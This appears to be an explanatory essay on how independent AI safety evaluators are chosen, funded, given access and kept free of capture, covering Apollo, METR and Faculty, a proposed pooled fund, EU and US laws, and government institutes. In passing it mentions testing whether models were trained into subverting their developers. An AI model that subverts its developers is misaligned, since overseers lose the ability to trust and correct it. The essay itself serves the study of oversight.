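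Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a test ended early, Apollo would need the logs or OpenAI's confirmation to report it. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours. Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, which is much better than leaving it out silently, but readers wouldn't know whether it was a trivial detail or the main result.

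Even an evaluator with favourable terms may soften a report to protect the relationship. Wijk and colleagues knew that a damaging report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They acknowledge that this affected their judgement calls when drafting, editing and redacting, though they stand by their conclusions. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. The company limited them to thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in their private report, and they paraphrased some of the others.

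METR described similar pressures in its pilot with four developers in early 2026. The companies couldn't veto the public report, but METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also let companies withdraw without public notice before they approved the use of their information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew.

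Readers can infer from these admissions that the bias probably makes reports gentler, but they can't tell by how much, because nobody outside has seen the sentences the evaluators decided to leave out.

### Did OpenAI keep its pledge?

Altman had promised evaluators employee-like access, but the November agreements gave them much less. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the four evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. If someone OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). After OpenAI's dismissals in October, employees may be reluctant to start such a conversation.

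Mother Jones points to a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. thezvi objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, even though checking this was a main purpose of embedding evaluators. The three dismissed researchers also regard the agreements as a retreat from the pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls that in his last week at the company he heard evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they had to, after Altman's promise.

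OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and can use a set process to get statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, a manager at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models most important for assessing safety claims. ITPro reports that OpenAI also presented the programme as part of its commitments under September's White House accord, a voluntary agreement between the American government and leading AI companies.

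The critics are right about the pledge, since an employee can normally read the company's messages and talk to colleagues without an approved list. METR's arrangement at Anthropic shows that a developer can offer more. Apollo's work may still be valuable, because it will test specific claims, such as whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for subverting their developers, and will report which questions it couldn't assess. The approved list is the more serious flaw. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as a reason for using outsiders, but outsiders who talk only to people the company has chosen are unlikely to find many blind spots.

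### Do resident inspectors lose their independence?

An evaluator who stays for months can follow up surprises and learn whom to ask, but may come to share the company's view of what is normal. Economists use the term "capture" for a regulator's drift towards the interests or outlook of the firms it oversees, and industries with resident inspectors have some experience of it.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at American nuclear plants and moves them to another site after at most seven years. Regulations require plants to give them office space and the same access as regular employees, and forbid staff to announce an inspector's arrival. Yet in 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. The Government Accountability Office later concluded that resident inspectors had known of warning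 signs, including acid deposits and clogged air monitors, but had not been alarmed by them. The commission had considered the plant's operator a good performer.

After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its bank supervision. In his 2009 report, he found that staff deferred too much to banks and were reluctant to speak up. One person he interviewed claimed to have seen capture set in within three weeks. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, economists at the New York Fed, found in 2020 that banks which received more attention from supervisors held safer loans and didn't grow more slowly. Their results suggest that close supervision can work, but don't show that stationing supervisors inside banks is harmless, because they measured attention rather than where supervisors worked.

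The inspectors at Davis-Besse already had the evidence but needed someone with less confidence in the operator to look at it, so keeping them off site would not have solved the problem. Colleagues who stay outside the developer could provide that second look for an embedded AI team, but only if they can see the evidence. After the March exercise at Anthropic, METR (2026) shared even a redacted version of its 26-page report with only some of its own staff. Rotating the embedded team would help too, though each newcomer would need time to learn the developer's systems.

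Anthropic repeated Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors when it gave METR access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. He told Global Security Mag that big banks have teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of process, while six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Krell's company sells security services, but his point about team size is sound. A small team that can't read everything has to ask employees what matters, and the employees' answers will tend to reflect the company's priorities.

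### A proposal for standing access

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a proposal led by the research organisation GovAI, describes how a permanent arrangement for outside evaluators could work. Evaluators would get the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar risk assessments or as senior alignment researchers. They could ask for anything else, and the developer would have to give a specific reason for refusing. To protect its secrets, a developer could supervise the evaluators, keep them away from unrelated work, limit what they take off site and require a waiting period before they join another company.

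The assessment would be continuous, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months, including any recommendations the developer hadn't addressed. The developer could redact narrowly defined sensitive information, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and tell readers whether a redaction affected their conclusions. The developer would publish a plan for adopting the recommendations it accepted, and a senior safety executive would be accountable for the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and eventually to a government body if the company's governance failed.

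Suppose an evaluator learns that a team stopped its biological tests early, three weeks before a launch. Under the proposal, the evaluator could ask for the logs and interview the team. If the safety executive did nothing, the evaluator could go to the board, and the public would later learn what happened from the quarterly report. These powers are far stronger than anything OpenAI agreed to in November, and they add regular reporting and escalation to the kind of access METR already has at Anthropic.

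Quarterly reports are a poor fit for release decisions. If reports come out every 13 weeks and launches fall at random between them, the public will wait an average of six and a half weeks after a launch to learn what the evaluators knew. The proposal also concentrates on risks from AI that developers use internally. Its recommended minimum covers agent monitoring, security controls on agents and model alignment, but not tests of whether a model could help a customer build a weapon. Charnock and colleagues want later assessments to have a broader scope. A developer could extend the arrangement to dangerous capabilities by treating every threshold decision as a major change and giving the evaluators' report to the board and the public before the release.

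## Who should choose and pay the evaluator, and what do laws and government institutes change?

A developer that promises wide access still decides who gets it, so an evaluator that wants to be asked back has a reason to write a mild report, even if nobody edits it. How strong that reason is depends on who selects and pays the evaluator and who can end the work. Developers already work with paid contractors, donor-funded groups and government institutes. Researchers have also proposed a compulsory fund that assigns evaluators to AI developers, but nobody has set one up.

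| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with the developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Donor-funded evaluation by invitation | Developer, if the evaluator agrees | Donors | Developer, by closing access; donors, by not renewing grants |
| Pooled levy with assigned evaluators | Fund administrator | Developers, through a compulsory fee | Administrator, under published rules |
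| Government institute | Government | Taxpayers | Government; also the developer, where access is voluntary |

### Faculty's contract with Anthropic

Anthropic chose Faculty, which Accenture owns, and pays it directly. Anthropic can presumably decline to renew the contract. Faculty will evaluate and red-team models, check whether they behave as intended and test their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work.

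The hope of renewal can be worth far more to a contractor than one year's fee. Suppose an evaluator makes a profit of $2 million a year from a contract that the developer renews 90% of the time. Counting the current year, it can expect 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 years of work, worth $20 million. If a harsh report cuts the chance of the next renewal to 60%, the report costs the evaluator

(0.9 − 0.6) × $20 million = $6 million

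on average, or three years' profit. A single contract that the developer can neither cancel nor renew would remove this cost.

It wouldn't remove Accenture's other interest in Anthropic's success. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). These consultants help other businesses adopt the model. If Faculty reported that a new version of Claude could help someone build a weapon, its colleagues at Accenture might find Claude harder to sell.

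Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Anthropic wants evaluation funded from pooled or government sources in the long term, and will use several evaluators with different funding until then. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that it is awkward to announce this goal while paying for an evaluator. But the position is consistent, because no such fund exists and legislatures could take years to create one. Using several evaluators could also expose leniency, provided that a contractor and a donor-funded group sometimes answer the same question about the same model, so that their answers can be compared.

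Anthropic also isn't Accenture's only AI partner. Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025), and it plans to evaluate other developers' models too. This makes it less dependent on Anthropic but gives it a stake in the whole industry's sales. It could report that one company's model was worse than another's at little risk to its business, but it would risk more if it reported that both were too dangerous to sell.

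### METR's donors and its invitations

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, so a developer can't punish it by withholding a fee. According to RAND (2024), the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic funders, committed about $38 million in October 2024 to a joint project by METR and the research institute RAND. The project was to include testing each new generation of leading models before release. By August 2026, METR had reported commitments of about $71 million. That is a lot for a non-profit, but only about 7% of what Anthropic itself expects to invest alongside Accenture.

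Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. That reply doesn't address friendships, former jobs or donors' other investments. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

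It's hard to say which way such ties would push METR. A donor with Anthropic shares could lose money from an alarming report, while a donor who fears AI might be more impressed by one. METR's November report on Anthropic's pace of progress was unwelcome enough to suggest that no donor was silencing METR, but it was also the kind of report that a worried donor might expect. Publishing the donors' stakes in AI companies would help readers more than another assurance that the companies don't pay METR.

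METR also depends on developers for things that donors can't supply. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish control over the design of an evaluation from control over the resources it needs. They count a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control, because the donor can't withdraw it at will during the funded period. They count free computing credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control.

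Relying on OpenAI for credits may be a smaller problem for METR than relying on it for access. Spread over three years, $71 million would give METR about $24 million a year, and the $400,000 of credit that OpenAI supplied for the Hugging Face investigation is less than 2% of that. METR could probably have paid for the computing itself, but only OpenAI could provide the transcripts and early access to an unreleased model.

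Donor funding also shifts the cost of checking commercial products onto charity, and a donor's budget doesn't automatically grow when developers release more models. Kalkar and colleagues argue that developers should pay because they create the risks, profit from the products and know most about them.

### Rules against conflicts of interest

AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluation that Conrad Stosz and others published in 2025, sets minimum conditions for an evaluation to count as independent. Evaluators should at least be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and ideally examine its internal workings. According to a summary by Adan and colleagues, they also need enough time and computing power, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of the results.

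Under the standard, anyone who directly owns equity in the company being evaluated, or whose immediate family does, should also take no part in the evaluation. This rule is easy to apply because people either own equity or don't. But it applies only to individuals, so on its own it wouldn't stop a consultant with no Anthropic equity from working for a firm that depends on Claude for its income.

More than 100 people, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, signed the open letter published on 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal. They wanted embedded evaluators to meet at least three conditions: leading AI companies must not own or govern them, they must have no other significant commercial business with those companies, and their payment or rewards must not depend on their findings.

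Accenture's joint business group seems to plainly violate the second condition. The third is less clear. Anthropic can pay Faculty a fixed fee regardless of its findings and still consider them when deciding whether to renew the contract. If "reward" includes future work, almost every renewable contract with a developer violates the condition. If it covers only the current fee, the condition doesn't remove the $6 million incentive in the earlier example. The signatories didn't rule out payment by developers altogether, perhaps because there are so few other sources of money.

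Brundage and colleagues propose rules for an auditing profession. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with developers, and people moving between a developer and an auditor would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Standard terms of engagement would stop developers from shopping around for a favourable auditor. For example, if one evaluator insists on seeing the training logs and another doesn't, a developer with something to hide will prefer the second. Standard terms would require both to insist on seeing the logs, though the developer could still pick whichever team had been more lenient in the past.

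The proposal also grades audits by how much confidence they justify. At the lowest of its four levels, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the developer tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the developer, but Brundage and colleagues say the two highest levels aren't yet feasible. Such grades would let a reader distinguish a contractor's quick check from a long investigation, even if both were called independent.

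Many of the people behind these rules have an interest in them, because they would benefit from more demand for outside evaluation. Brundage's co-authors include staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce, and Stosz was at Transluce in January 2026, ten months before OpenAI announced its agreement with the organisation. But several of the rules would be inconvenient for evaluators. A strict cooling-off period would stop METR from hiring some of the people who know most about developers' systems, and would stop METR's staff from going straight to better-paid jobs at Anthropic.

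An evaluator could satisfy all three sets of rules and still be chosen by the developer. Preventing that requires giving someone else the authority to choose.

### How a pooled fund would assign evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues describe such an arrangement in detail. They work in AI evaluation themselves, so they too might benefit from it. In their proposal, a law compels developers to pay a fee that depends on the expected amount of work, and an oversight body, which could sit inside or outside government, decides which organisations are qualified for which kind of evaluation. The process then runs as follows:

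1. A fund administrator, governed separately from the body that approves evaluators, asks them for bids.
2. Each bidder submits a plan that states the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence it needs.
3. A committee with fixed terms checks the bidders' expertise, security and conflicts of interest, and compares prices only among bids that are good enough. If several qualify, it rotates the work or holds a competition.
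4. The developer can object to a bidder that has a documented conflict or lacks a qualification, but it can't choose a replacement.
5. The fund pays the evaluator for completing agreed stages, such as collecting the data and delivering the evidence, whatever the conclusion.

If the developer refuses to hand over evidence, an arbitrator makes a binding decision. The evaluator may also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Without this option, a developer could withhold the worst test logs and hope the evaluator would pass the model because it had found nothing alarming.

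When someone other than the developer assigns the evaluator, the evaluator no longer has an incentive to please the developer. But if it is paid a fixed fee for each completed stage, it earns the same whether it stops after the obvious prompts or spends another month looking for better ones. In Gujarat, the reforms combined assigned auditors and central payment with random repeat measurements. The proposed fund has a reserve for repeat tests and incident response, which neither developers nor the original evaluators could veto. Its administrator could use part of the reserve to have a second team try to get stronger results than the first.

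Kalkar and colleagues oppose paying evaluators more for finding more failures. Such a bonus would bias an evaluator whose report the public takes as neutral. Economists' work on opposing advocates suggests that somebody should have a reason to search hard, so the bonus makes more sense for the second team, if the report states that this team was looking for danger.

### What the fund's models can and can't support

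Kalkar and colleagues borrow from several existing institutions. The closest in how it is funded is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies. Congress created it in 2002, after a series of accounting scandals. Companies must pay a fee to support it, and those that refuse face legal action. The stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its budget.

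The board shows that a government can make an industry pay for oversight without letting individual companies bargain over the price. Listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors, and the board inspects the auditors' work afterwards, so it isn't a precedent for assigning evaluators. It is closer to Brundage and colleagues' proposal for an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit that could withdraw an AI auditor's accreditation under government-approved standards.

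The Health Effects Institute comes closer to separating who pays for an evaluation from who chooses the evaluator. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry jointly fund it to study the health effects of air pollution. One committee oversees the research and another reviews the results, independently of the sponsors and of each other. In 2000 the institute published a reanalysis of two studies that had linked fine particles in the air to deaths. Industry groups had attacked the studies, but the reanalysis largely confirmed the original findings.

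But research on air pollution seldom decides whether a particular car can go on sale next month, so a carmaker has less reason to fight over each project than an AI developer has to fight over a threshold decision. The institute's researchers could also work for years on a question, whereas an evaluator has to finish while the model is still current.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority uses a simpler method that wouldn't need a fund. It can require a financial firm to be reviewed by a "skilled person", appointed by either the authority or the firm. The firm pays in both cases, even when the authority chooses the reviewer. A government that wanted to start quickly with AI could copy this method for the most dangerous models and set up a pooled fund later.

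A voluntary fund would be weaker than either. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, is funded by a trust that originally received $130 million for six years. Trustees separate the board's members from Meta, which protects individual members from retaliation, but the board still relies on Meta to put more money into the trust. AI developers that promised to fund evaluators through a trust could also let the money run out.

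### Capture and the shortage of evaluators

If developers captured the fund, they would do more damage than if they captured a single contractor, because one administrator would choose every evaluator. Suppose two developers pay 80% of the fees. They might persuade lawmakers that evaluations are too slow and that the fund should reward speed, without ever speaking to an evaluator. American drug regulation has a similar weakness. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees towards the review of their products. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, after the regulator negotiates targets with the industry, including how quickly it completes reviews.

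Evaluators could capture the fund too. Kalkar and colleagues say that the few qualified people mix socially with developers' staff and tend to have similar ideas about AI's risks. If the committee drew its members from the same circle, it might keep rewarding familiar methods. Kalkar and colleagues would keep both developers and evaluators out of the fund's governance, have an outside accountant audit the fund each year and require a publicly accountable body to approve its fees. These measures would expose misspent money, but they would do less about a committee that sincerely prefers people who think as its members do. Reserving a share of the work for new evaluators and publishing the reasons for rejecting bids would help more with that.

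There may also be too few evaluators to choose from. Barnes has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading developer's model releases at about two months, so five such developers would release 30 models a year. If one team needed eight weeks to evaluate each model, the work would take 240 team-weeks a year and require more than five teams, each working 46 weeks. If biology, cybersecurity and AI research each needed a separate team, the total would rise to about 16 teams, not counting repeated tests or incident investigations.

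Conflict-of-interest rules further reduce the number of eligible evaluators. For example, if eight organisations could test whether a model can help with biological weapons, but three did other business with the developer and two had recently hired its staff, only three would be eligible. If two of those were busy, the committee would have only one option. The fund could ease the shortage by paying for training, as Kalkar and colleagues suggest, and by letting specialists from small organisations work in one team. It could also assign evaluators to a developer for two or three years at a time, so that releases don't have to wait for a new round of bids.

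Kalkar and colleagues want the system to cover much more than catastrophic risks, including AI tutors and software that screens job applicants. Those uses can harm people now, and a fund limited to the developers' own list of catastrophes would let developers decide which risks are evaluated. But covering more uses would require many more evaluators. The fund could reasonably start with models near a dangerous-capability threshold, where one wrong estimate could do the most harm, and add other uses as the profession grows.

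### What the law requires

By October 2026, no American state required that an outsider run fresh dangerous-capability tests before each release, though the European Union came closer to doing so. The table separates requirements to have an evaluation from rules about who may call themselves an evaluator.

| Rule | Is evaluation compulsory? | What outsiders examine | Who selects them | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
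| EU code of practice | For companies that sign, with exceptions | Models that may pose systemic risks | Developer | Enforcement from August 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year, for large frontier developers | Catastrophic-risk assessments | The law names no selecting body | From 2028 |
| California SB 813 | No | Whatever the customer commissions | Customer, from a state-approved list | State approval by 2028 |
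| California AB 1405 | No | Nothing; the law creates a register of AI auditors | Customer | Registration by 2029 |

The EU's code of practice helps developers of the most capable models show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs its safety and security chapter promises that both its own staff and qualified, independent outsiders will evaluate a model. It can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if a genuine search (the code's example is a public call lasting 20 business days) finds no qualified evaluator. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

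These exceptions are practical, given the shortage of evaluators, but the developer decides whether they apply. Signing is also voluntary. A company that doesn't sign must satisfy the AI Act in some other way, and the act requires it to evaluate its models but doesn't require outsiders to take part. The act also gives the European Commission powers that no contract provides. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, demand the access they need, and fine a developer that refuses.

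Illinois has the strictest AI audit law in the United States. SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires yearly third-party audits of large developers from 2028. According to Kalkar and colleagues, auditors must be competent and financially independent of the AI companies, but the law doesn't specify who chooses them. Developers will probably choose their own auditors unless the state adds a rule. The state will also have to work out how an auditor can be financially independent of a developer that pays for the audit.

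An audit of a risk assessment can miss a capability that a new test of the model might find. For example, a developer's safety framework might call for 200 attempts at a cyberattack task. If its staff run all 200, record them accurately and report no successes, an auditor could inspect the logs and truthfully pass the developer. A capability tester with better software might still get the model to succeed on the third attempt.

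A yearly audit also comes too late for many releases. If a developer releases a model every two months, most of the year's models will have been on sale for months by the time the auditor arrives. The auditor can hold the company to account for earlier decisions but can seldom influence the next one in time.

California has moved more slowly. SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets the state's Government Operations Agency approve independent verification organisations that can demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. Its companion, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state. Bommasani and colleagues had called third-party evaluation a key instrument for transparency in 2025, but neither law requires developers to hire an evaluator. Regulating evaluators first may be sensible, because compulsory evaluation without qualified evaluators would produce a lot of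 poor reports.

Companies might volunteer for verification, even if no law requires it, when passing could help them in court. In May 2026 Connecticut created a pilot scheme with up to five approved verifiers, and a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This makes a pass more valuable, so it also strengthens the incentive to find a lenient verifier if companies choose and pay their own.

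### The White House accord and the pending bills

In September 2026, leading developers signed an accord with the American government in which they promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord isn't a law, and nobody can sue or fine a company for breaking it. Each company can hire its own auditor, which is why Kalkar and colleagues regard the accord as an endorsement of self-regulation. It could still help an outsider persuade a reluctant executive to grant access, since the company has publicly promised to have an auditor.

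Two federal proposals would go further, but neither had become law by October 2026. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July with support from both parties, would require organisations licensed by the Commerce Department to evaluate very large developers every six months and verify that the developers are reducing catastrophic risks. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which was still a discussion draft, also provides for audits twice a year and would make licensed evaluators immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct.

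Immunity would protect a small evaluator from a developer that threatened to sue over an unfavourable report. But it would also protect an evaluator that did careless work, unless someone could prove the carelessness was deliberate. A narrower rule could protect evaluators from claims by the developer but still let people harmed by a negligent report sue them. The draft would also override some state laws on AI, so Illinois's audits might never begin in their present form.

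Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an attack that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. This is a much higher bar for action than developers have set for themselves. OpenAI strengthened its protections for Astra when it couldn't rule out a critical capability, but a similar finding from a government evaluator might not justify action under Anthropic's draft. The company would have good reason to want certainty before a government blocked a product, but evaluators can rarely provide it.

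### Are government institutes more independent?

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation don't need developers' money. Government testers can also work with officials who have classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that most private evaluators lack. The British institute's simulated attacks on computer networks showed that a public body can build its own demanding tests.

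Neither the American nor the British institute had a general legal power to make a developer hand over an unreleased model. The American one, which began inside the Commerce Department's standards agency, signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test models before and after release, as FedScoop reported in 2024. Under voluntary arrangements, a developer can refuse to submit a model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.1. Britain's institute could use that model after its release, like any customer, but it couldn't make Anthropic wait. Although such a tester is publicly funded, it has the same problem as METR, because a developer that dislikes its findings can offer less access next time.

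Public funding can also be small or insecure. Britain committed an initial £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its institute, while Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American one in 2024. An institute with a small budget may have to rely on the developer for computing power or limit itself to a few days of tests. A minister can also cut the budget after an embarrassing report without giving the report as the reason.

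Both institutes belong to ministries that want their national AI industries to grow. When the American institute published its first evaluation, its director at the time called the work a milestone in "our mission to fuel continued American innovation while preventing malicious use". Those aims can conflict when an important American product is about to be released. The British institute's ministry also negotiates with the companies whose models the institute tests. In 2025 the ministry signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI about using AI in public services and, in OpenAI's case, about possible investment in Britain.

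Changes of government can alter what an institute looks for. In February 2025 British ministers changed "Safety" to "Security" in the British institute's name and announced that it wouldn't focus on bias or freedom of speech. That June the Trump administration dropped "Safety" from the American institute's name and put more emphasis on innovation and on threats from foreign AI. These changes show that elected politicians can redirect an evaluator without changing any individual report. Dangerous capabilities remained part of both institutes' work, so the changes aren't evidence that either has softened a result.

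An institute with no financial tie to a developer can still have a reason to favour it. In September 2025 the American centre reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance and security, and the commerce secretary presented this as proof of American dominance. The measurements may well have been right, since anyone could download DeepSeek's models and check them. But the government had an interest in DeepSeek doing worse than the American companies.

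International testing could reduce the influence of any one government's interests, but only if several countries run the tests. Adan and colleagues studied three joint exercises by an international network of government institutes and found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, led by Singapore and Britain, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing and contributed to the analysis, but there is no record that it ran any of the models. Its tasks may have caught problems that the leaders would have missed, but they didn't provide a second measurement, so a joint report from ten institutes isn't equivalent to ten separate tests.

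Governments could reduce political pressure on their institutes by giving directors fixed terms, setting budgets for several years and legally requiring the institutes to publish findings on a set date. A power to demand access would do more to make the institutes independent of developers, as the European Commission's new powers may show. The two federal proposals would instead have the American government license private evaluators. That would protect evaluators from developers that want a lenient report, but an administration that wants American models on sale quickly could refuse a licence to an evaluator whose reports repeatedly delayed them.
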